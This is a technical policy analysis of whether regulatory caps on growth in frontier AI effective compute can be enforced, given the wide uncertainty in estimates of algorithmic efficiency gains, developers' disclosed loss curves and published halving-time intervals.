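The measured efficiency gain depends on the reference method as much as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency multiplier grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute rises. Compared with dense transformers, it stays at 2x, though this depends on their assumption that the gain is constant. Even without that assumption, a multiplier measured against an old method can keep rising after developers have stopped improving their methods.

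This would matter for a cap. Suppose a developer trains a new transformer with four times the compute of its predecessor and no change in methods. Effective compute has grown by exactly 4x when measured against the predecessor's methods, but by almost 7x when measured against the LSTM, using the exponents above (own arithmetic). A regulator who kept an outdated reference would count some of the effect of added compute as better methods. The regulator could avoid this by using the predecessor's methods as the reference, but would have to update it with every generation.

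### Measuring more often

In Davidson's example, developers discover the mixture-of-experts design when training runs use 10²² FLOP and then scale up to 10²⁵ FLOP. A single comparison with dense models at the end shows a 4x gain. If the developer instead compares each new model's methods with the previous model's, the first mixture-of-experts model shows a gain of about 1.8x and later models with the same design show none, so the recorded gains multiply to only about 1.8x (own arithmetic).

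Both answers are correct. The first gives the saving compared with training a dense model at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second excludes the part of that saving that came from adding compute later. But a regulator can't expect to get the long-run figure by multiplying the gains of successive generations.

Davidson wants to know whether AI could improve rapidly without more hardware, and an estimate inflated by growing compute would make that look too likely. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, when compute has grown only a little, so the inflation should be small. A small inflation is plausible when comparing models made close together in time, but much less so for a historical estimate that spans ten years of growing compute.

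Forethought roughly estimates the difference using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With compute growing as it actually did between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency multiplier doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of the growth at that fixed level came from the transformer. Over a 12-month generation, these rates give multipliers of 3.3 and 1.9 (own arithmetic).

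*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(Q, C) × C

Q is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until Q reaches C. Capability then stays at C² until the developer adds compute. Real innovations are less extreme than in this formula, since a mixture-of-experts model or a transformer saves some compute even in small runs.

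### Tuning can look like a scale effect

A gain can also appear to change with scale because researchers tuned one method better than another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), studies new optimizers said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe sped up training by up to 2 times for a 100-million-parameter model. Many of the claimed gains therefore came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

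Wen and colleagues found that, with careful tuning, no new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves of two optimizers could also cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so the optimizer that is ahead partway through a run can end up behind.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offer a different explanation for the shrinking advantage. Tuning every large model from scratch is impractical, so researchers use a rule to carry settings over from smaller ones. Three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the rule was suitable, but their advantage quickly disappeared when it wasn't.

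The two studies used different amounts of text for models of a given size, so they don't settle whether the advantage shrinks. Their estimates at a little over a billion parameters differ by a factor of about 1.3 (own arithmetic), although both groups tuned their models with unusual care. Such comparisons are sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute.

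### What small experiments can establish about frontier training

Small experiments can show whether a new method works and whether its advantage grows over the range tested. They also expose mistakes that historical data would not reveal, such as multiplying gains that overlap. But they can't determine the multiplier at the frontier to within a factor of a few, as a cap requires.

This is because an error in the exponent of the multiplier formula, γ_new/γ_old − 1, has a larger effect the further the researcher extrapolates. To extrapolate from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP with an error of no more than a factor of 1.5, a researcher would need to know the exponent to within about 0.03 (own arithmetic). For the modern and Retro transformers it is 0.045, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically no dependence on scale. Over a millionfold increase in compute, an exponent of that size would nearly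 double the multiplier (own arithmetic), which alone would use up almost all of a 2x cap.

Small tests understate some frontier gains but may overstate others, so a regulator cannot correct the estimates by assuming that they are always too low. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the benefit of filtering data may shrink. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

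Researchers have tried to identify which innovations depend on scale. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes tests on a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation helped at every size, while multi-query attention, which saves memory, mattered much more in large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the study behind that article, found that the scale-dependent innovations it examined all changed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. The cause is unclear, and mixture-of-experts designs don't fit the pattern because they usually change a different part of the model.

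Post-training is even harder to study this way. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a small model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought thinks such training probably depends strongly on scale but knows of no study that measures how its multiplier changes with compute.

Test runs at 1% of a frontier model's compute would require much less extrapolation. The exponent would need to be accurate only to about 0.09 to keep the error within the same factor of 1.5 (own arithmetic). For a frontier model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, each test run would use 10²³ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as the largest runs of Patel and Han. Outside researchers rarely have that much compute, and they don't have access to the developers' unpublished methods.

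## What developers have disclosed about their own models

Frontier developers could run large-scale comparisons themselves, and they know exactly how many operations each training run took. But until November 2026 they published almost none of their measurements, and the best-known figure from inside a developer was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

### Amodei's guess of 4x a year

In January 2025, Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that progress was cutting the cost of training a model of given ability by "maybe ~4x/year". He started from a 2020 study's estimate of 1.68x a year, which by our arithmetic matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. He thought progress had probably sped up a good deal since then, but gave no calculation for the new figure.

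The guess also seems to cover more than training methods. Amodei includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, says that new generations of hardware have the same effect, and notes that the 1.68x figure left both out. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he described the trend as costs falling fourfold each year, "give or take". Gundlach and colleagues used a rate of 30% a year for the fall in chip prices in their price study. If that rate applies here, better methods would account for a 2.8x gain each year, and the halving time would be about eight months instead of six (own arithmetic).

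Amodei's examples are also about cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. By our calculation, that is a 6.3-fold fall per year in the price of running a model, not of training it.

Amodei writes in the essay that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. By our calculation, a company would need seven or eight of the 1.2x improvements to reach 4x in a year, while a single 10x improvement would take it well past that.

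Amodei treats reinforcement learning as a separate development. It was so new in early 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. His 4x guess therefore appears to leave out the part of training that was then improving fastest.

### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, in support of the proposal for common limits, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The losses were all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

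METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, analysed the series two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased November model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years (own arithmetic).

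The factor of seven is uncertain because a fit like this estimates a starting level, two slopes and a breakpoint from about a dozen models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

Mowshowitz points out that losses stayed similar from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

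Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, starting with Claude 1 in 2023. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The last three points are unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss for the November model.

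### Why a loss curve does not give a multiplier

To get a multiplier from the faster fall in loss, an analyst has to convert the losses into effective compute and then divide by the growth in physical compute. The scaling law L = E + K/C^γ, with effective compute in place of C, gives the conversion:

growth in effective compute = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/γ)

Neither the lowest achievable loss, E, nor the exponent γ is known for OpenAI's code. E must be below 0.732, because the November model reached that level. The Chinchilla constants imply a γ of about 0.178 if the developer allocates compute optimally, while Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for small modern transformers. Both estimates come from ordinary text, and γ may be different for code.

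The table starts from a loss of 0.90 and gives one year's growth in effective compute at METR's two rates (own arithmetic):

| Assumed E | Slow rate, γ = 0.178 | Fast rate, γ = 0.178 | Slow rate, γ = 0.093 | Fast rate, γ = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1x | 2.9x | 1.3x | 7.7x |
| 0.4 | 1.3x | 8.2x | 1.6x | 56x |
| 0.6 | 1.5x | 62x | 2.3x | 2,700x |

Growth of 2,700x in a year is not believable, but the losses alone do not rule it out. The comparison between periods varies less from row to row. In every row, a year at the fast rate equals about eight to ten years at the slow rate on a logarithmic scale.

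Even a correct entry from this table could include growth in physical compute, so it would not be an efficiency multiplier. If the true figure for the fast period were 8.2x, better methods would account for all of it if OpenAI used the same amount of physical compute throughout the year, but almost none of it if OpenAI used eight times as much at the end as at the start. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. With those figures, an analyst could at least tell whether the 2026 models lie on the old scaling curve or below it.

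### Competing explanations for the faster fall

One possibility is that AI is speeding up the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast. Davidson attributes another part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without any increase in research effort. But doubling the speed of research would not by itself make loss fall four to ten times as fast.

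gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread, offers a less dramatic account and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated improvements together. gw cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model code-named Spud brought two years of research to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to METR's breakpoint.

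gw's account also includes larger training runs, though gw does not claim to know that they happened. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI would have had far more computing power than its recent models had used, and could have scaled up in several steps. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for at least one bigger run. Scaling up would have reduced loss quickly even with no new methods.

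The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the switch would have hidden some of the progress between those models. That could make the early line too flat, but it cannot explain a sharp fall in 2026.

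The choice of test text matters more for the recent models. Raschka says developers still have to work out what share of the training mix should be code. If OpenAI raised that share, its models' loss would fall faster on code than on other text, and the curve would overstate general progress.

The backlog explanation fits the evidence best. It accounts for both the long flat stretch and the fall, and for why Anthropic, which had no such stretch, shows a less distinct change. Help from AI could also have contributed to both companies' progress in 2026. The difference matters to a regulator mainly because a backlog runs out, so the rate would slow again, whereas a speed-up from AI's help could continue or grow.

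### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

In the December reply, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This is the most direct statement by a developer on the division between hardware and methods, though it is a judgement without a published multiplier. If "dominated" means at least that better methods supply more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, a model with four times its predecessor's effective compute has an efficiency multiplier above 2 and less than twice the hardware (own arithmetic).

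Kaplan also said that most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure mentioned earlier. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far less and that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude.

An upper bound on training compute is not enough to calculate a multiplier. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have followed one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP or one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, since both are below the bound. Physical compute would have doubled in the first case and grown eightfold in the second, so the same growth in effective compute would give multipliers that differ by a factor of 4 (own arithmetic).

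The disclosure shows a weakness in the studies of benchmark scores, which rely on outside estimates of training compute. If the estimate for one model is three times too high, the study understates that model's efficiency by a factor of three. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the measured yearly rate of improvement would not change. But if the estimates were correct two years ago and are three times too high now, the measured rate is too low by a factor of 1.7 a year (own arithmetic). The studies' confidence intervals do not account for an error that grows this way, because the researchers could not detect it.

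### Gains that pretraining loss does not record

Kaplan's reply also compares losses with scores on the AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures for seven models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
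| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives these scores for GPT-4o and o3, and credits much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at loss would have seen almost no change between the two models. The fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.902 corresponds to a rise in effective compute of 7% or less under every combination of E and γ in the earlier table (this report's calculation).

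Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives an estimate of the missing gain in terms of compute. If the two models differ only in pretraining, and each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, the loss figures imply that GPT-4.5's 10-point lead is worth between 1.2x and 2.8x in effective compute, depending on E and γ. On the same scale, o3's 22-point lead is worth between 1.5x and 10x (own arithmetic). The estimate is crude because both assumptions are doubtful and the exponents come from other data, but even its low end is much larger than anything recorded in the loss figures.

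Loss can also err in the other direction. It fell suddenly in 2026, but two general measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, showed no corresponding jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe how METR models the MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Three of them proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises.

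They suggest that performance depends on two abilities: predicting the next token and using many output tokens well. A loss test measures the first, since it scores each prediction separately and always supplies the correct preceding text. Benchmarks such as those in the ECI and MCI let a model write at length, so it can try an approach, correct a mistake or start again. A model that uses output tokens better can therefore score higher on benchmarks even when its loss hardly changes.

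According to the note, the balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Capability could therefore have improved steadily even though neither ability did, if the models' use of output improved quickly while loss was flat and more slowly once loss began to fall. The table above fits the first half of this account. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis and says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

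If the hypothesis is right, a loss-based multiplier was too low as a guide to capability for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and may be too high for the models of 2026. A regulator could not correct the multiplier with one fixed factor for post-training. A larger test set would not help either, since it would only make the measurement of loss more precise.

### Whether the old average still applies

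Capability trends have also shifted, but at different times from the trend in OpenAI's loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the ECI of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast.

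On this reading, both companies got their speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got its speed-up later. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, since agents were not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the reinforcement learning explanation some support. It found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

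A change in trend can also be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores and found that it fits well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR had argued against a jump alone. This matters for limits on each model because a jump happens entirely within one generation, while an average rate spreads it over several.

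Doubling the rate of efficiency gains squares the multiplier. The 2024 regression's revised halving time of 6.1 months gives 3.9x over a 12-month generation. If the rate has since doubled, the halving time is about three months and the multiplier is 15x (own arithmetic). Capability trends also reflect hardware growth, so a doubled ECI slope doesn't establish that efficiency gains doubled. But the regression's data end in 2023, before any of these breaks, so its confidence interval does not apply to the 2026 rate.

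Recent models reflect current methods, but there are few of them, and METR's four-to-ten range comes from less than a year of data after the break. The choice of period can affect the estimate more than the statistical error within either period. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to begin appearing at a loss of 0.70. OpenAI's loss would take about 17 months to fall there from 0.732 at the 2022–2025 rate, but two and a half months at the 2026 rate (own arithmetic).

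## Whether the error bars exceed the caps

A historical rate of progress helps a regulator enforce a cap only if the uncertainty in the rate is small compared with the cap. To check this, the ends of each published interval have to be converted into multipliers and set against caps of 2x, 4x and 6x. Ho and colleagues provide the three best-documented intervals for the halving time, all for pretraining:

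- the preprint interval, 5 to 14 months (95%, rounded)
- the revised interval, 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%), for the preferred equation in the NeurIPS version
- the combined interval, 2 to 22 months (90%, rounded), for several equations together

All the conversions and comparisons below are own arithmetic. Where a sentence credits a figure to a study, the figure is the study's own.

### Multipliers for three generation lengths

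The formula M = 2^(t/T) gives the efficiency multiplier M for a generation of t months and a halving time of T months.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Combined interval, fast end | 8.0 | 64 | 512 |
| 3.3 months | Revised interval, fast end | 3.5 | 12.4 | 44 |
| 5 months | Preprint interval, fast end | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
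| 8 months | Widely cited central estimate | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 11.3 months | Revised interval, slow end | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 14 months | Preprint interval, slow end | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 22 months | Combined interval, slow end | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Over 12 months, the slow ends of the three intervals give multipliers between 1.5 and 2.1, while the fast ends give 5.3, 12.4 and 64. Whether a cap is workable therefore depends mainly on the fast end of the range, which the data constrain least.

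Rounding also changes the results at the fast end of each interval. For the preprint interval, the unrounded value of 4.5 months gives 6.3x over 12 months, while the rounded value of 5 months gives 5.3x. For the combined interval, 1.7 months gives 133x, while 2 months gives 64x. Ho and colleagues doubt values this fast, so the top row is better read as showing how little the data rule out than as a plausible forecast.

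### How much hardware growth a cap leaves

A cap K limits the product of hardware growth and the multiplier, so the physical growth left to the developer is K/M. For a 12-month generation this gives:

| Halving time | 2x cap | 4x cap | 6x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.03x | 0.06x | 0.09x |
| 3.3 months | 0.16x | 0.32x | 0.48x |
| 5 months | 0.38x | 0.76x | 1.1x |
| 8 months | 0.71x | 1.4x | 2.1x |
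| 11.3 months | 0.96x | 1.9x | 2.9x |
| 14 months | 1.1x | 2.2x | 3.3x |
| 22 months | 1.4x | 2.7x | 4.1x |

A value under 1 means that the successor must use less physical compute than its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor took 10²⁶ FLOP and the halving time is 5 months. Under a 4x cap, the successor may use only 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter less. It would still have four times the effective compute, because better methods alone would more than quadruple effective compute if physical compute stayed the same.

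The hardware limit stays constant when the halving time is t/log₂K. For a 12-month generation, that is 12 months under a 2x cap, 6 months under a 4x cap and 4.6 months under a 6x cap. All three intervals for the halving time include values above and below 6 months, so a regulator who knows only these intervals can't say whether a 4x cap would let a developer double its hardware or force it to cut back.

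The other two caps sometimes give a clearer answer. Under a 2x cap, the developer must reduce its hardware at every halving time in the revised interval, though only by 4% at the slow end. Under a 6x cap, it can add some hardware at every halving time in the preprint interval. So a regulator can sometimes tell whether a cap forces a developer to cut hardware or lets it add more, even when the interval is wide, as long as the answer is the same across the whole interval.

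It is also fairly clear that a 4x cap on 12-month generations would slow the industry down. Ho and colleagues estimate that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold between 2014 and 2023, with hardware contributing a factor of roughly a million. Total growth averaged about 14x a year, and hardware growth alone averaged more than 4x. It is uncertain whether developers would have to slow their hardware growth or reverse it.

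If the regulator turns the cap into a hardware limit, a wrong estimate of the halving time can let effective compute grow far beyond the cap. Suppose the regulator assumes a halving time of 8 months and allows 1.4 times the hardware. If the true halving time is 5 months, effective compute grows 7.5x instead of 4x. At 3.3 months it grows 18x, and at 2 months about 90x. Errors in the other direction have a smaller effect. At 14 months it grows 2.6x, about a third less than the cap allows.

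The problem gets much worse as generations get longer. Under a 4x cap, the revised interval leaves between 1.1x and 2.8x for hardware if a generation lasts 6 months, and between 0.09x and 1.3x if it lasts 18 months.

### The generation length at which an interval fills the cap

The width of an interval can be compared directly with a cap. On a logarithmic scale, width is the ratio of the fastest multiplier to the slowest, and it grows with the length of the generation:

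M_fast/M_slow = 2^(t/T_low − t/T_high)

T_low is the shortest halving time in the interval and T_high the longest. Setting the ratio equal to K and solving for t gives the break-even length:

t* = log₂(K) / (1/T_low − 1/T_high)

At this length the interval is as wide as the cap, so the historical rate can no longer distinguish a model at the legal limit from one that makes no progress. A model exactly at the limit according to the fast end of the interval has no more effective compute than its predecessor according to the slow end.

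| Interval | 2x cap | 4x cap | 6x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 14 months | 7.8 months | 15.6 months | 20.1 months |
| 3.3 to 11.3 months | 4.7 months | 9.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 to 22 months | 2.2 months | 4.4 months | 5.7 months |

For a 12-month generation and a 4x cap, only the preprint interval is narrower than the cap. That interval is also the oldest of the three, and Ho and colleagues replaced it after correcting errors in their data.

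The table understates how wide the two later intervals are relative to the preprint's, because they are 90% intervals and the preprint's is a 95% interval. At 95%, the unrounded intervals are 4.5 to 14.3 months for the preprint, 2.4 to 14.8 for the revised estimate and 0.9 to 24.6 for the combined one. The break-even lengths for a 4x cap are 13.1, 5.7 and 1.9 months, respectively.

Defining generations as short can make a cap wider than the uncertainty only if it loosens the yearly limit. A 4x limit every 4.4 months permits about 44x a year, which is the width of the combined interval over a year. If the regulator instead holds the yearly total at 4x and divides it into four steps of 1.41x, the cap and the interval shrink in the same proportion. The yearly rate a cap allows therefore determines whether it is wider than the uncertainty in the average. That rate would have to exceed 2.9x on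 the preprint interval, 6x on the revised interval or 44x on the combined one.

### Disagreement between methods

The central estimates also differ, from about 1.6x a year in Patel and Han's matched experiments to about 60x in the study of catch-up progress. That range is about 37-fold, nine times as wide as a 4x cap. The fastest figures measure how quickly others reproduce an existing capability, which is weak evidence of how quickly the leaders advance, so the range should not be treated as one error bar.

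| Estimate | What it covers | Gain over 12 months | Hardware growth left under a 4x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, matched experiments | Pretraining | 1.6x | 2.5x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, component experiments (current and earlier totals) | Pretraining | 2.1x and 2.2x | 1.9x and 1.8x |
| Ho and colleagues, combined equations | Pretraining | 3.0x | 1.3x |
| METR time horizons | Includes post-training | 3.6x | 1.1x |
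| Ho and colleagues, joined benchmarks | Includes post-training | 6x | 0.67x |
| Scher, median score level | Catch-up | 16x | 0.25x |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up | 57x | 0.07x |

Without the catch-up rows, the central estimates still differ by a factor of 3.8, nearly as large as a 4x cap. Part of that difference arises because the studies count different gains. The pretraining estimates differ by a factor of 1.9, and the two estimates that include post-training differ by a factor of 1.7. A regulator who specified which gains count would remove much of the disagreement between central estimates, but each estimate would still have its error bars.

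The time-horizon estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The calculation uses logarithms. It divides the growth of the horizon by the horizon's sensitivity to compute to get the total growth in effective compute, then subtracts the growth in hardware.

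With invented numbers, suppose the horizon doubles twice in a year, and each doubling of compute alone lengthens it by half a doubling, a sensitivity of 0.5. Effective compute must then have doubled four times. If hardware supplied two of those doublings, methods supplied the other two, a multiplier of 4. If the sensitivity were 0.4, effective compute would have doubled five times, methods would have supplied three of those doublings, and the multiplier would be 8. This modest error in the sensitivity changes the multiplier by a factor of 2, which is half of a 4x cap on a logarithmic scale.

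The real estimate has the same weakness. Its 95% interval runs from 2.0x to 37x a year, so after 5.7 months the top of the range is already 4 times the bottom, which is as wide as a 4x cap. The interval is far too wide, although it is in one respect the most relevant, since it covers post-training and recent models.

Pooling the studies doesn't solve the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four estimates into one of 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. After 10.4 months, the high and low ends of that range differ by a factor of 4, as much as a 4x cap allows. Even that range is probably too narrow, because Tadepalli sets its width to the average width of the four intervals, so disagreement between the central estimates does not widen it. The lowest central estimate, 1.09x a year, excludes scale-dependent innovations and falls below the pooled range.

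Tadepalli considers a different kind of cap, which the uncertainty affects just as badly. It would limit "efficiency returns", the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Tadepalli's model, keeping this number at or below 1 prevents AI research from accelerating itself indefinitely on fixed hardware. The baseline estimate is 1.07, so a regulator would have to cut efficiency returns by about 6%. But the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the top of that interval, the cut would have to be 60%, while in 44% of the simulations efficiency returns are already within the cap.

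A developer catching up with the leaders at 16x a year would use up a 4x allowance in six months on unchanged hardware, and one catching up at 57x a year would use it up in about four. Catch-up rates vary greatly with the level of performance, from 8.6x to 210x a year across the score levels in Scher's weighted average, excluding the extreme result at 45 points. A cap designed around the leaders' average could therefore be very tight for a follower, and the regulator could not work out how tight from any single catch-up figure.

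### The average rate and the next model

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that the intervals describe an average over many models and years, whereas a cap applies to one model, which somebody can measure. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about which measurements to use, but both would measure the models themselves, so neither proposal needs a historical halving time.

The objection is correct for a regulator with full access to the developer's training records and enough compute to rerun the old methods. Everyone else still has only the average, because outsiders cannot calculate the multiplier for a particular pair of models. Developers publish some losses and benchmark scores, but hardly ever the physical compute used to reach them.

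Access may not be enough either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Measurements of training efficiency would be sensitive for the same reason, so even if a regulator had stronger legal powers than METR, outsiders would still be unable to check its conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The assessment covered the speed of research, which is a broader question than a model's multiplier, so it shows only that access does not guarantee a precise answer.

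Using the average for each new model is less reliable than the intervals suggest, because single steps vary more than the average does. Amodei describes many efficiency improvements worth 1.2x and a rare one worth 10x. Suppose progress averages 4x a year, a 10x improvement arrives once in five years, and smaller ones are spread evenly over the whole period. Then efficiency rises 2.5x in four of the years and 25x in the other. A regulator who relied on the average to enforce a 4x cap would allow no growth in hardware. With one new model a year, four would fall well below the cap and one would exceed it about sixfold.

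The historical record looks similarly uneven. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain between 2012 and 2023. Their current total of 3,360x averages 2.1x a year, and their earlier total of 6,930x averages 2.2x. Without the move to transformers, the current average falls to about 1.2x. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes relies largely on the same experiments and reaches a similar estimate. Excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he finds that learning algorithms have improved by about 30% a year since 2018. The transformer itself improved efficiency by about 77x at the compute typical of 2017, though this is an extrapolation from small models. A developer that switched to it in one generation under a 4x cap would have had to cut its hardware to about a twentieth of its previous level.

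A delay in using new methods can have the same effect, even without an unusual discovery. According to gw, OpenAI put two years of accumulated research into one model in early 2026. With a halving time of 8 months, two years of progress is an 8x efficiency gain, compared with 1.7x for an average 6-month generation.

To estimate the range for the next model, the regulator has to combine two errors. On a logarithmic scale, with s for the standard error or spread from each source:

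s_next² = s_average² + s_step²

Nobody has published enough multipliers for successive frontier models to measure the spread of single steps, so the following table assumes a spread of a factor of 1.5 over 12 months. This is mild, since the five-year example above has a spread of 2.5. The table also assumes that improvements arrive independently, so the spread grows with the square root of the generation's length. Each ratio is the top of a range divided by the bottom, at the confidence level of the original interval.

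| Interval | Ratio over 12 months, average | Ratio over 12 months, next model | Break-even length for 4x, average | Break-even length for 4x, next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 14 months | 2.9 | 6.8 | 15.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 3.3 to 11.3 months | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 to 22 months | 44 | 55 | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |

The preprint interval changes most. It fits inside a 4x cap over 12 months as an estimate of the average, but it is wider than a 6x cap as a prediction for the next model. A spread of only 1.25 between single steps would make the prediction interval as wide as the 4x cap. Better historical studies could narrow the estimate of the average further, but they would not reduce the spread between single steps.

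Halving a generation's length halves the logarithmic error from the average rate, but it reduces the spread of single steps by only about 30%, because that spread grows with the square root of the length. Dividing a yearly allowance into smaller steps therefore makes the historical rate a less accurate predictor of each step, relative to the cap.

All of this assumes that the old average still applies. Cotra and Denain found a faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, which puts that assumption in doubt. The ranges in the table don't account for any lasting change in the rate of efficiency gains.

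### When a cap is wider than the uncertainty

If historical rates are the only evidence, none of the three caps is wide enough for a 12-month generation once the spread of single steps is included. A 4x cap on 6-month generations does slightly better. It is wider than the next-model ranges from the preprint and revised intervals, but narrower than the range from the combined interval, and it permits 16x growth in a year.

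The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a developer that wants to use most of its allowance than for one that stays well below the cap. If a developer keeps its hardware constant for a 6-month generation, average progress brings a gain of 1.3x to 2.3x on the preprint interval and 1.4x to 3.5x on the revised one. Both ranges are below 4x, so the regulator would need a closer look only if there were signs of an unusually large innovation.

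If the regulator can measure the new model's own multiplier, the error of that measurement matters instead of the historical intervals. For a cap of K, the measurement's 95% range is as wide as the cap when the error factor reaches K^(1/3.92), which is 1.19 for a 2x cap, 1.42 for 4x and 1.58 for 6x. A useful measurement needs a smaller error than this, because at an error factor of 1.42, a measurement under a 4x cap would be no more useful than the historical rate at its break-even length.

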